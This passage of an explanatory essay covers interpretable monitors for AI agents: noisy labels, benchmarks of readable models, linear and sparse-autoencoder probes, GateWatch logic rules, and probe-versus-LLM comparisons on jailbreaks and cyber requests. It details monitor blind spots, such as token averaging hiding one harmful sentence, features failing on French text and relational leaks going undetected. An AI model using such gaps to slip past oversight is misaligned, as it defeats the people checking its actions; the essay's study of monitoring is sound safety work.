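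Semenova and colleagues suggest a simple check before a long search for a readable model. If several very different methods reach about the same accuracy without overfitting, the Rashomon set may be large and the search is more likely to succeed. They also studied what happens as the class of models grows, for instance from trees of depth one to trees of depth seven. On all 52 datasets they tried, the best model's error fell at first while the Rashomon ratio held steady or grew. Then the error levelled off and the ratio fell. The turning point was often a good place to stop adding depth.

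When harm is rare, a monitor that never raises an alarm has a tiny error, so it belongs to the Rashomon set, along with many other useless monitors. The set is then large and contains a very simple model, but this doesn't show that a simple monitor can detect harm. The argument becomes relevant to monitors only when the error measure weights missed harm heavily enough to exclude the silent monitor.

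### What noise does, and what it hides

In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue that so many models are nearly as good as the best because labels are noisy. Whether a released prisoner is arrested within two years depends partly on things that no table records, such as whether they find a job. Clerks also make mistakes. The paper cites estimates that between 8% and 38.5% of the labels in real datasets are wrong.

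Some arithmetic shows one effect of this. Take a model that is wrong on a share e of cases, and flip each label at random with probability ρ. The model's measured error becomes

ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e,

so the measured gap between any two models shrinks by the factor 1 − 2ρ. For a network with a true error of 2% and a small tree with a true error of 5%, the result is:

| Share of labels flipped | Network's measured error | Tree's measured error | Gap in percentage points |
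|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 5.0% | 3.0 |
| 10% | 11.6% | 14.0% | 2.4 |
| 20% | 21.2% | 23.0% | 1.8 |
| 30% | 30.8% | 32.0% | 1.2 |

With θ at 0.02, the tree joins the Rashomon set somewhere between 10% and 20% noise, although neither model has changed.

The paper argues that noise leads analysts to choose simpler models. Noise makes a model's error vary more from sample to sample. On 1,000 cases, the tree's measured error has a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points with clean labels and 1.3 points with a fifth of them flipped. Training results therefore become a worse guide to new cases, and flexible models are affected most because they can most easily fit chance patterns. A careful analyst notices that accuracy drops from training to validation data and switches to a simpler class of models. A larger share of the models in that class are good, which improves the odds that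 one of the good ones is simpler still.

The researchers tested the links in this chain. When they added noise to four real datasets, cross-validation, which scores each model on data held back from its training, selected shallower CART trees. Across 19 datasets, the share of good models fell as the model class grew more complex. They also flipped up to 25% of the labels in 12 datasets, repeating each noise level 25 times, and found that the number of good trees of depth four rose with the noise on average. Even without flipped labels, noisy data such as the COMPAS and FICO records had more good trees than clean data such as the Monk problems. The researchers concede that the link from noise to large Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments like these, without tight theoretical bounds.

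Re-arrest depends partly on chance, so when a decision tree and a neural network score the same, the tree really is as accurate as the network.

A monitor's labels are different because they concern facts, such as whether the payroll file left the company. If the reviewers mislabeled a fifth of cases, the noise is only in the log. The tree in the table still misjudges 5% of emails and the network 2%, but scoring them against the log makes the gap look smaller than it is. A company that finds its neural monitor scores no better than its simple one should therefore have someone recheck a sample of the labels before it believes the result.

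The argument also weakens with more data. Analysts choose simple models for noisy data because flexible ones overfit, but overfitting shrinks as the number of cases grows. If an agent's logs record millions of actions a month, that may be enough data for a neural network to average out the noise.

### When the columns or the model's form are wrong

A simple model can still fit clean data. The encryption rule had no noise, and a tree with four leaves captured it perfectly. But with clean data there may be only a few good models, and whether one of them is readable depends on its form. Suppose an agent's run is harmful exactly when at least five of ten warning signs are present. A scoring system can express this rule by giving one point per sign and raising the alarm at five. A tree needs 462 leaves, so someone who tried only trees would conclude that the problem needs a black box.

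Poor columns reduce accuracy more, and they can also hide the loss. If the log records where an attachment came from but not what the message says, a tree and a network trained on that log will both miss salaries pasted into the body, and they may well be equally accurate. A network that reads the message itself could beat them both. Equal accuracy on a table shows that the simple model got about as much out of the columns as the complex one did, but not how much both models miss because of what the columns leave out.

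### What the benchmarks measured

Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent comparison of readable methods in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. They tested 16 methods on 216 real datasets, 137 for predicting a number and 79 for predicting a yes-or-no answer. They tuned each method separately for each dataset, which took more than 700,000 training runs in all, and limited ordinary decision trees to a depth of six.

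When the task was to predict a number, the methods ranked clearly. Explainable boosting machines came first, followed by a group that included symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula. Plain linear models came near the bottom. Monitors classify cases, though, and on classification tasks the ranking almost disappeared. The researchers scored each classifier by F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are real. Explainable boosting machines kept a slight lead and naive Bayes, a simple probability model, did badly, but the other methods' scores overlapped. The researchers could not predict from a dataset's size, balance or shape which method would do best, so a designer has to try several.

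In this comparison, GOSDT, which searches for optimal trees, was about as accurate as the standard greedy method, though the greedy method did slightly better. GOSDT's trees were much smaller but took roughly a hundred times as long to find. GOSDT was also unusually sensitive to class imbalance, so it may perform poorly on rare harms unless the data are reweighted.

Billa and colleagues included no opaque models, so their results rank readable methods only against each other. (They also count k-nearest neighbours as readable. It compares each new case with stored examples, so the only way to read its rule in full would be to read the whole log.)

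*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 papers covering 430 datasets. Neither additive models nor neural networks were consistently better on the most common measures, including AUROC. Networks tended to do better on larger datasets and on those with more columns, although this advantage narrowed over time. This fits the point about overfitting, since a network needs many cases before its flexibility helps. However, only 35% of the comparisons reported the network's size, so readers often can't tell whether the additive model was compared with a strong network.

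In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) ran their own comparison of seven kinds of additive model and seven common machine learning models. Across 68,500 runs on 20 tabular datasets, they found "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability. Making a model more readable therefore need not reduce its accuracy, though it may on particular datasets. Interpretability was also hard to score. Billa and colleagues point out that the study's criteria gave decision trees a low mark, and most people who have read a small tree would disagree with that score.

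In a 2022 paper in the *Journal of Big Data*, Sofie Goethals and colleagues measured how much accuracy readable models lose when they have to be very small. They used 90 tables with yes-or-no verdicts and allowed each readable model at most seven elements, such as the rules in a rule set or the weights in a linear model. They compared the best readable model on each table with the best opaque one, drawn mainly from random forests, support vector machines and neural networks with a single hidden layer. The opaque model was more accurate on 69% of the tables. The difference was small on most tables and very large on a few, and on some the readable model was clearly more accurate.

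The study's figures show that the opaque model is usually more accurate, but usually only slightly. A popular account of the study, INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, gives nearly the reverse impression. It reports that on almost 70% of the datasets one could use a readable model without losing accuracy.

The study also found that gaps tended to be larger on tables where no straight line or plane separates the two classes, and smaller where more of the data was noise, which agrees with the argument from noisy labels. When the researchers trained the small model to copy the opaque model's verdicts instead of the original labels, it did slightly better on average, perhaps because the opaque model had filtered out some of the noise. The gain came on the tables where the opaque model had been ahead.

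The opaque models in the 2022 comparison are now old. Large ensembles and neural foundation models pretrained on many tables now lead on tabular data. A small tree that came close to a random forest in 2022 may be further behind the best current method, so the accuracy gaps measured then are best treated as minimums.

### How a small gap can be a large one

A difference of one percentage point in accuracy is usually negligible when the classes are about equally common, but it can matter a lot when one class is rare. Suppose one email in 10,000 is harmful and a monitor catches 90% of the harmful ones. If its false positive rate rises from 0.1% to 1.1%, its accuracy falls by only about one percentage point, but the share of its alarms that are real falls from one in 12 to one in 123.

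Averages over whole datasets don't show whether a readable monitor is good enough, because they rarely report performance at such low false positive rates. The gaps in the 2022 study were also uneven. A typical loss of almost nothing doesn't help a company whose log is one of the few with a large loss, and the company can't tell whether it is until it trains an opaque model for comparison. Rudin similarly sees black boxes as a useful way to find out what performance is possible, even where she would not deploy them.

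### When the raw input is text

Suppose the task is to infer a customer's rating from a written review. The obvious table has one column per word, and the obvious readable model gives each word a weight and adds up the weights. "Good" and "not bad" are favourable reviews, while "bad" and "not good" are unfavourable. As with the encryption rule, no set of separate weights can get all four right.

Adding a column for each pair of words would solve the problem for those pairs, but "hardly bad" needs another column, and "I wanted to like it" is unfavourable without containing an unfavourable word. The list of columns soon becomes too long to read and still misses most of the ways to express disappointment. A neural language model handles such phrases because it has learned from vast amounts of text how words change each other's meaning. Atrey and colleagues (2025) compared readable and opaque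 models on this task and found that performance generally improved as interpretability fell, though with exceptions.

For images, Rudin suggests building the readable part into the network. One network she describes identifies a bird by comparing parts of the picture with typical parts from its training images, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow, and adding up the similarities. Networks of this kind were about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were based on. A person can follow the final sum, but not how the network computes each similarity. A short rule list would have the same problem if its first question were "does this message reveal someone's salary?" and a language model supplied the answer, because nobody could read how the model produced the answer that matters most to the list.

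### What carries over to monitoring

Much of the data on an agent's actions is already in tables. A log can record how many files the agent opened in the last minute, whether it asked for a new permission, which folder an attachment came from and whether the recipient works for the company. These columns have plain meanings, and a program can fill them in without interpreting any language. The benchmarks give good reason to expect that, on such data, a well-built readable model will be nearly as accurate as an opaque one that uses the same columns. The argument from noise is weaker here than in medicine or criminal justice, because computers record most actions exactly. The case for simple monitors here depends mainly on how good the columns are.

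Columns like these don't capture the meaning of a conversation. If an agent writes to a colleague, "As we discussed, please approve the transfer today", the log can include the sender, the recipient and the time. But word counts aren't enough to establish whether the two ever discussed a transfer, because that depends on everything they wrote before. A readable monitor can still check whether the transfer exceeds a limit or goes to a new account, but a person or another model has to read the messages to judge whether the agent is lying.

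## Can a person read a classifier built on a network's activations?

A monitor can't tell from word counts whether the agent and its colleague ever discussed a transfer, but the activations of the agent's own network may contain that information, because the network has processed every word that passed between them. Researchers call a classifier trained on activations a probe. The simplest probe is a weighted sum, much like the email monitor that gave 2, 2 and 1 points, except that the numbers going into the sum have no names. Several groups have tried to name them, and their tests show how much accuracy a probe loses as a result and how far the names can be trusted.

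### How a linear probe works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token. In Gemma-2-9B, a Google model that many of these studies use, the list has 3,584 numbers and the stack has 42 layers. To build a probe for payroll leaks, a company would take these steps:

1. Run the agent on past emails and save the activations from one layer.
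2. Label each email harmful or harmless.
3. Average the activations over the tokens, so that each email, long or short, becomes one list **a** of 3,584 numbers.
4. Fit a list **w** of 3,584 weights and a constant b.
5. Choose a threshold and raise the alarm on any new email that scores above it.

The score is **w**·**a** + b, where **w**·**a** means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. Most probes then squeeze the score into a number between 0 and 1:

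p = 1 / (1 + e^−(**w**·**a** + b)).

Suppose a classifier uses three activations instead of 3,584, and their averages for an email are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. If the weights are 2, −1 and 3, and b is −1, the score is 1.6 − 0.3 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.9, which gives p = 0.71. The monitor raises the alarm if the threshold is 0.5, but not if it is 0.8.

Logistic regression is the usual way to fit the weights. It adjusts **w** and b to bring p as close as possible to 1 for the harmful emails and 0 for the harmless ones. With 3,584 weights and only a thousand emails, some choice of weights can fit almost any labels, even random ones. The method therefore penalises large weights, and the company has to test the probe on emails it held back from training.

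The labelled examples need as much care as the fitting. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a lot could go wrong, such as requests for medical advice. They had a language model write the training examples, but the first examples relied so much on particular words that a probe could have learned only those words. So they changed how they generated the examples, and discarded any that a simple word-count classifier could sort by giveaways such as "minor" or "trivial". They also chose layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B by comparing results on held-back data.

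Averaging over tokens can miss harm confined to one sentence of a long message. Suppose an email has 200 tokens, of which five score 6 and the other 195 score −1. The average is about −0.8, so the email passes. Using the highest score instead would catch it, but would also raise a false alarm whenever one harmless token scored high. An attention probe learns a second list of weights that decides how much each token counts, which helps it pick out the few that matter. In McKenzie and colleagues' tests, attention probes did best overall, plain averages came close behind, and probes that used only the last token consistently did badly.

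### Why the sum is hard to read

A person could print out all 3,584 weights of a linear probe, but the individual weights mean little on their own. If a model has two activations, 3 and 1, and a probe has weights 1 and 0, the score is 3 and the probe seems to depend only on the first activation. Rotating both lists by 45 degrees changes the activations to 1.41 and 2.83 and the weights to 0.71 and 0.71. The probe now seems to depend equally on both activations, but its score is still 3, and the two versions give the same score in every other case too.

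An engineer could rotate a large model's activations, adjust the weights that use them, and get a network that behaves almost identically. As Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues note in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), there is little reason to think that any single activation is special. The information is in the combination of activations, and any one of the classifier's weights mostly reflects the axes this network happened to end up with.

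The network transforms each neuron's value separately, so rotating a layer's neuron values would change the result. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) uses this property in a detector that gives all but a few neurons a weight of zero, which makes the sum short. But a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so the reader still has to find out what each neuron stands for.

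Lipton raised a more general version of this problem when he questioned whether linear models are easier to interpret than deep networks. A deep network usually works on raw or lightly processed inputs that people understand, such as the words of a message. A linear model needs heavily engineered inputs to perform as well, and the engineering makes them hard to understand. In work on clinical records, Lipton and his colleagues found that linear models could approach a neural network's performance only by using inputs that lacked a plain meaning.

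A linear probe is an extreme case, because a network with billions of parameters produced its features. A probe on layer 20 depends on everything that the first 20 layers do to the text, and the weighted sum is a small last step. A language model that reviews the email at least starts from text that people can also read. The probe does have one advantage on Lipton's list, which is that its training is easy to check. Logistic regression with a penalty on the squared weights has a single best solution, so two teams with the same activations and labels should get the same probe. But neither team can tell from this which emails the probe will miss.

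### Sparse autoencoders: an attempt at inputs with names

If the trouble is that each concept is spread over thousands of activations, one remedy is to translate the activations into a longer list in which each entry stands for one thing. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that learns such a translation. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) describes its use in three steps:

1. An encoder turns the activations into a much longer list of numbers, called features.
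2. The largest few features keep their values and all the others become zero.
3. A decoder tries to rebuild the original activations from the features that remain.

SAEs are trained to rebuild activations accurately, and many versions also penalise the number of active features. Researchers hope that the most efficient way to describe a piece of text with few features is to have one for each concept in it. One SAE in Kantamneni and colleagues' study has about 131,000 features, with about 114 active on a typical token.

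The autoencoder learns its features without labels, so they have to be named afterward. Usually a program collects the passages on which a feature is most active and prompts a language model to describe what they have in common. *From Input to Output* (2026) notes that this requires scanning a whole body of text, which is a lot of computation when only a few features are of interest. To check a description, researchers can have a language model use it to predict how active the feature will be on new passages. Neuronpedia, a public website, already has feature descriptions for many SAEs.

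An SAE probe is a linear probe on these features. Kantamneni and colleagues compute each feature's average value on the positive and negative examples, keep the k features with the largest difference, and fit a logistic regression to those alone. They used k = 16 for interpretability and k = 128 for performance. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) selects features in the same way. With 16 features, the probe resembles a points table in which features such as "salaries and pay" and "outside email addresses" each contribute to a total, and a total above a threshold raises an alarm.

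### What named features cost in accuracy

Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes with ordinary ones on 113 yes-or-no tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one statement follows from another. For each task, they first chose whichever of five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and a small neural network, did best on validation data. When they added SAE probes to the options, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the tasks, and average performance on new data fell slightly.

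The researchers had expected SAE probes to be most useful when the data were poor, because a few meaningful inputs leave less room for overfitting. They tried training sets as small as two examples, sets with only 5% positive cases, and sets with up to half the labels flipped. SAE probes gave no benefit on average in any of these conditions.

An earlier Anthropic study found that SAE classifiers performed slightly better than ordinary probes. It used a single dataset, and its SAE classifiers took each feature's highest value anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same with their own SAE probes, the share of tasks on which these beat ordinary last-token probes rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when they added attention probes, which also use the whole text, to the ordinary methods. Much of the apparent advantage therefore came from seeing more tokens. *Sparse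 Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, agrees that the choice of baseline matters, but warns against attributing every disagreement between studies to it, since they also differ in their features and classifiers.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the idea by training probes to recognise harmful requests, including ones wrapped in jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into complying. They kept some jailbreaks out of training so they could test the probes on unfamiliar ones. An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of about 0.999 even on these. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Probes with around 20 features fitted it well and also did well on similar new requests, but they were distinctly worse on the unfamiliar jailbreaks, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

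Smith and colleagues considered two explanations. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, in which case even perfect features would not give a short rule, or the SAE may fail to capture the concepts that matter. They had some evidence for the second, because the SAE's reconstruction of the activations had lost information that was useful to a linear probe. When they trained the probe on the reconstructed activations instead of the real ones, its AUROC was 0.048 lower on unfamiliar data and 0.002 lower on familiar data.

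*SynthSAEBench* (2026) adds stronger evidence that the SAE features are the problem. It uses artificial activations built from known features, so vague concepts or bad labels can't explain the results. Ordinary linear probes recovered the true features with an average F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE reached about 0.88.

These results led Smith and colleagues to put less effort into SAEs, though they still found SAEs useful for debugging data. In an early version of their experiment, one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless requests was active on question marks, because the harmless set contained questions and the harmful set contained only instructions. They removed this difference and others before running the main comparison, so the ordinary probe also benefited from what the SAE had revealed. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly found that a feature for full stops could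 tell AI-written text from human text because of how the examples happened to end. They showed that an ordinary probe would have revealed this flaw too, since it scored punctuation highest when they ran it over 2.8 million tokens of general text.

### Probes on an agent's tool calls

Most of the 113 tasks have little to do with agents. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026), of the bank Barclays, built two SAE probes that run just before an agent acts. One predicts whether the next step needs a tool, such as a database search. The other predicts whether the tool call will be low, medium or high risk. A lookup counts as low risk, and sending an email or deleting an account counts as high. Both probes average the activations over the last 32 tokens before the action.

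Tatsat and Shater trained the probes on recorded agent runs and tested them on held-back runs from the same source, then on a different benchmark without any retraining. They also trained ordinary probes on the raw activations for comparison:

| Test | Gemma 3 27B, raw | Gemma 3 27B, SAE | GPT-OSS 20B, raw | GPT-OSS 20B, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool needed, same source | 81.0% | 71.4% | 81.8% | 75.3% |
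| Risk level, same source | 96.3% | 88.5% | 94.0% | 90.3% |
| Tool needed, new benchmark | 81.9% | 77.7% | 84.7% | 87.6% |
| Risk level, new benchmark | 52.9% | 43.7% | 52.2% | 46.6% |

The raw probes outperform the SAE probes on every test except one with GPT-OSS. The risk figures make the SAE probe look better than it is. About 89% of the tool calls in the GPT-OSS test were low risk, so a monitor that always answered "low" would have scored within two points of the SAE probe. The SAE probe recognised 49 of the 69 high-risk calls.

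Tatsat and Shater accept the loss of accuracy because they want evidence that an auditor can inspect. For risk, that evidence is sometimes persuasive. The strongest features in Gemma have descriptions such as "usernames, passwords, authentication", which fit a warning about a dangerous call. The descriptions for tool need, which include "legal and formal language" and "high-freq common words, punctuation", are less helpful. It is hard to see how an auditor could use them to decide whether the probe was right.

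The probes also have between 200 and 2,000 features each, too many to read in full. Reading only the strongest features works for some models and not others. When Tatsat and Shater set the ten strongest features to zero in the GPT-OSS tool-need probe, four of ten verdicts changed. In the Gemma probe, removing the strongest 200 changed only one of ten, so no short list of features explains Gemma's verdicts. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) uses SAEs more modestly, to study why agents call tools when they don't need to.

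### GateWatch: a rule that fits on one line

A person can read a whole probe only if it uses far fewer features. *GATEWATCH* (Spanioli and David, 2026) presents a system that cuts the number to about four and replaces the weighted sum with a small logical rule.

GateWatch first turns every SAE feature into three yes/no questions. A feature *fires* on a token when its value exceeds a fixed threshold. GateWatch records whether each feature fires on the last token, anywhere in the text, and at least twice. Gemma-2-9B has 42 layers with 16,384 features each, which makes about two million questions.

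To pick a few of them, GateWatch ranks each question by how differently the two classes answer it:

r = |P(yes given harmful) − P(yes given harmless)|.

A feature that fires in 70% of harmful emails and 10% of harmless ones scores 0.6. GateWatch keeps only the K questions with the highest scores.

The ranking step scores each feature separately, so it may miss useful combinations, as Spanioli and David acknowledge. In the encryption rule from the earlier email log, neither the recipient nor encryption separates harmful emails from harmless ones by itself, so both score zero. GateWatch's rules can express this exclusive-or pattern, but the ranking may discard the features before the search for a rule begins.

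GateWatch then tries three ways of building a rule from the questions it has kept.

*Compile* starts with a logistic regression and turns it into a circuit of logic gates. Suppose the regression has three yes/no inputs: salary data (b₁), bank details (b₂) and a conversation with the company's own accountants (b₃). It raises the alarm when

1.9b₁ + 2.1b₂ − 4.2b₃ − 1.6 ≥ 0.

Rounding gives 2b₁ + 2b₂ − 4b₃ − 2 ≥ 0. Since each input is 0 or 1, there are only eight cases to check, and the alarm sounds in exactly those where

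(b₁ OR b₂) AND NOT b₃.

Chip-design software can do this for much longer sums. The conversion is exact apart from the rounding, but the circuits averaged 6,157 gates before trimming, too many for anyone to read. So Compile tries replacing each gate with a constant or one of its own inputs, makes the replacements that harm performance least on validation data, and simplifies the circuit again. In one illustration, fixing a single gate at 1 makes others redundant, reducing seven gates to one.

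*Search* looks for short formulas made of AND, OR, XOR and NOT, without the regression. *Train* uses a network in which each node starts as a weighted mixture of all 16 possible logical functions of two inputs. Training adjusts the weights, and each node then keeps only the function with the largest weight.

GateWatch keeps the rule that does best on validation data within a limit on the number of gates. Each task had only 100 validation examples. If a rule is right 80% of the time, its accuracy measured on 100 examples has a standard error of four percentage points, so the choice depends partly on luck.

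One finished rule uses a single OR gate to sort support tickets into those for the IT department and those for human resources. A ticket goes to human resources if, on its last token, feature 15,919 of layer 9 fires or feature 11,269 of layer 41 fires. In Spanioli and David's test, this rule was right 72.7% of the time, against 62.0% for a full SAE probe. The rule is simple enough that a reader can list all four cases at a glance. But Neuronpedia describes the layer 9 feature as "instances of employment discrimination and related legal terms", and most questions to a human resources department concern other things, such as leave or pay. Either the layer 9 feature is broader than its description, or the layer 41 feature identifies most of the human resources tickets, and a reader can't tell which from the rule alone.

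### How accurate the small rules are

Spanioli and David tested GateWatch on 24 of Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 tasks. With at most five gates, the rules from Search used 3.8 features and 3.5 gates on average:

| Probe | What it has access to | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best of five ordinary probes for each task | One layer, last token | 83.84% |
| Logistic regression on raw activations | One layer, last token | 83.76% |
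| SAE probe, 16,384 features available | One layer, last token | 81.66% |
| GateWatch, up to five gates | All layers, all tokens | 80.49% |
| GateWatch, up to five gates | All layers, last token | 78.54% |
| GateWatch, up to five gates | One layer, last token | 74.02% |

With four features, GateWatch comes within 1.17 points of the full SAE probe and matches or beats it on 10 of the 24 tasks. (On one of the ten, 98.8% of the test cases belong to the same class, so a rule that always predicted that class would also have matched or beaten the probe.) But GateWatch could use features from every layer and token, while the probes it was compared with had one layer and one token. With the same access as the SAE probe, it trails by 7.64 points. Nobody has yet tested how much the ordinary probes would gain from the wider access, so the table probably understates how much performance a reader gives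 up by using a short rule.

Using a logical rule as the classifier seems to sacrifice almost no accuracy. Spanioli and David trained a logistic regression, a decision tree, a small neural network and a boosted ensemble of trees on the same features that each Search rule used. Their average accuracies ranged from 80.39% to 80.61%, compared with 80.49% for the rules. With only four yes/no inputs, there are no further patterns for a neural network to learn. GateWatch loses accuracy earlier, when it reduces millions of possible inputs to four.

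The average also obscures a clear difference between types of task. GateWatch beats the full SAE probe by 2.57 points on 13 tasks that depend on what a text contains, such as spotting spam or an angry tone. It trails by 5.58 points on 11 tasks that depend on how things relate to each other, such as judging whether two questions mean the same. This makes sense because a feature can fire on a concept wherever it appears, but four features carry little information about who did what to whom.

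For the office assistant, whether a message contains salary data is a question about content, while whether the finance director asked for this file to go to this person is a question about a relation. An agent can leak data by getting the relation wrong even when every individual word looks normal. GateWatch's tests used fixed sets of labelled texts and no live agents, so its performance on real leaks is unknown, but the distinction suggests that it would miss leaks that depend on a relation.

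### When two opposite cases become identical

Spanioli and David give a small example of what goes wrong when a rule has too few inputs. Two prompts have opposite labels. Eight yes/no features describe them as

01010011 and 01010000.

The prompts differ in the last two features, so a rule can tell them apart. If GateWatch keeps only the first four features, both become 0101. Any classifier that sees only those four features, even a bigger circuit or a neural network, must then give both prompts the same verdict and get one of them wrong.

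CORELS relies on the same limit in its search for rule lists. Suppose that 50 of 100 emails share the pattern 0101, and that 30 of those 50 are harmful and 20 are harmless. Every classifier on these features gets at least 20 emails wrong, so none can be more than 80% accurate. If the features are plain questions about emails, a designer who reaches this limit can think of a new question, but with SAE features the designer can only add more features and accept a longer rule.

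Adding features helps separate the classes, but it also leaves a rule with more patterns it hasn't seen before. In a task on detecting sadness in tweets, with eight features, 95% of the examples shared their pattern with an example of the opposite class. With 128 features, only 0.2% did, but nearly every tweet had its own pattern, and only about 7% of the test patterns had appeared in training. A rule has to generalise to the rest, and the more features it has, the more it depends on the ones that happen to be relevant.

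### What stays opaque

GateWatch's logic is fully readable. With at most five gates there are at most six inputs, so a person can write out every combination in a table of no more than 64 rows. But by Spanioli and David's count, the logic takes up less than 0.1% of the monitor's memory. To decide whether one feature fires, the program multiplies 3,584 activations by 3,584 encoder weights, adds a constant and compares the result with a threshold. The average rule uses 3.8 features, so it depends on about 13,600 encoder weights, nearly four times as many as an ordinary linear probe on the same model.

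The reader has to rely on descriptions of the features to understand the classifier, and those descriptions can be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified places in Italy almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.989, but its machine-written description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". An auditor who trusted that description would misunderstand any rule that used the feature, even if the rule worked.

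A description can also fit the examples it was based on but mislead readers about other inputs. Another of their features had the description "mentions of living rooms", and it detected the phrase in English text with an AUROC of 0.99. When they translated the text into French, the AUROC dropped to 0.64 because the feature didn't fire on the French phrase. A feature labelled "salaries and pay" might likewise ignore a payroll file in French, and someone reading the rule wouldn't know.

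Some rules are accurate even though their inputs, as described, seem unrelated to the task. One GateWatch rule classifies sentences as grammatical or not with 80.0% accuracy, higher than any of the ordinary probes chosen for comparison. Its inputs include features that supposedly stand for legal terms and financial performance. Another rule detects whether a passage answers a question, and its inputs include features for intellectual property and "crisis and emergency terminology". These features may respond to something useful that their descriptions omit, or the rules may exploit quirks in the test data. A reader can't tell which, and so can't predict when the rules will stop working.

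Standard quality scores for descriptions may not reveal such problems either. Researchers often average the scores over all features, but Smith and colleagues point out that a few features that fire constantly may be the hardest to describe. An SAE can then score well on average even if many of the features active on any given sentence make no sense. Smith and colleagues recommend giving more weight to features that fire often.

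GateWatch attaches descriptions to features only after it has chosen the rule, so a wrong description doesn't affect accuracy, and no accuracy test can reveal it. Someone has to test each description separately by writing messages that should activate the feature and others that shouldn't, such as a payroll file in French, a salary written out in words, or a harmless joke about pay. This is realistic for four features but not for 2,000, which is the best argument for rules as short as GateWatch's. However, Spanioli and David have not tested whether people understand these rules better than a linear probe's largest weights. Tests of the descriptions also cover only the messages that someone thought to write, whereas a rule about a recipient's address means the same thing for every email the agent sends.

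## How much detection do linear probes give up against neural monitors?

On GateWatch's tasks, an ordinary linear probe was more accurate on average than the short rules, and it adds almost no computation because the policy already computes the activations. A neural network could do the monitoring instead, such as a small one that uses the same activations or a language model that reads the text.

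Comparisons between linear probes and neural monitors are easy to misread because researchers use "probe" for both linear probes and small neural networks. A linear probe combines its token scores with a fixed rule, such as the mean or the maximum. Taking a maximum is not strictly linear, but researchers usually call such probes linear anyway. Nonlinear probes include attention probes and networks with hidden layers or a running memory of earlier tokens. Both kinds take little compute, but only linear probes have a formula that fits on one line. Several of the best-known results for "probes" come from nonlinear ones.

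### The gap at a low false positive rate

McKenzie and colleagues compared probes with language models at recognising high-stakes conversations. They trained the probes on about 8,000 synthetic examples and tested them on six outside datasets, including medical transcripts, mental health posts and records of tool use. Their attention probe, which used activations from Llama-3.3-70B, had an average AUROC of 0.916. The same model had an AUROC of 0.929 when they prompted it to judge the conversations.

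The two score almost equally by that measure, but at a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe detected 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language model 55%. If those rates held for the office assistant, the probe would miss 57 of the 100 harmful emails in a million, and the language model would miss 45. Each would raise about 10,000 false alarms. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the probes nor most of the language models could work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user.

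The 43% came from one of the probes that give some tokens more weight than others. The linear probe that averages all tokens had a slightly lower AUROC, but as the comparison with Llama shows, monitors with similar AUROCs can differ widely in how much they detect at a 1% false positive rate. Results also varied by dataset. The probes did worse than nearly all the language models on the mental health posts, and the researchers don't know why, but they beat every language model except Llama-3.3-70B on a multilingual set of harmful prompts.

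The probes' great advantage is that they need little computation. An attention probe on Llama-3.3-70B needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate language model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion, or a million times as many. This comparison leaves out the computation that produces the activations, so it holds only if the company already runs the policy and has access to its internals.

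### What size of classifier a linear probe can match

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic measured the same trade-off in another way in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025). They trained linear probes to recognise prompts that seek information about biological weapons, and compared them with separate classifiers of four sizes. The classifiers needed about 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much compute to run as the policy. All of them were trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts. The team scored them with a version of AUROC that covers only false positive rates between 0.1% and 10% and gives the lower rates more weight.

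The linear probe that averages over tokens did worse than even the smallest classifier. Two other linear probes performed somewhere between the 2% and 9% classifiers. One uses the highest value of a moving average of the token scores. The other appends a question to the prompt about whether it contains harmful biological information, and uses only the activations at the end of that question. By that point, the question may have led the policy to gather the relevant information in one place. The question adds about 3% to the policy's computation, while the moving average adds almost none.

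The team also retrained the policy's last layer as a classifier and left the rest of the network unchanged. This classifier performed about as well as the separate one that used 25% as much compute as the policy. Like the second linear probe, it reused the policy's computation and received the same extra sentence, so most of its advantage over that probe probably came from having a whole trainable layer instead of a weighted sum. This is some of the clearest evidence that linearity itself reduces detection. However, none of the attacks in the test were aimed at these classifiers, which is an important gap in the comparison.

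### A test on Gemini

The most detailed comparison is Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). It describes probes built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard to detect because defenders of computer systems ask many of the same questions as attackers. The work informed the probes Google now uses on Gemini.

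The team tested how the probes handled prompts unlike those in training. They trained most of them on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, and chose each probe's threshold using a separate set of short prompts. For the tests, they added very long prompts, averaging more than 900,000 tokens, made by surrounding a request with code from public repositories. For each design, they trained 100 probes from different random starting points and kept the one that did best on the validation prompts. They also prompted three Gemini models to do the same job.

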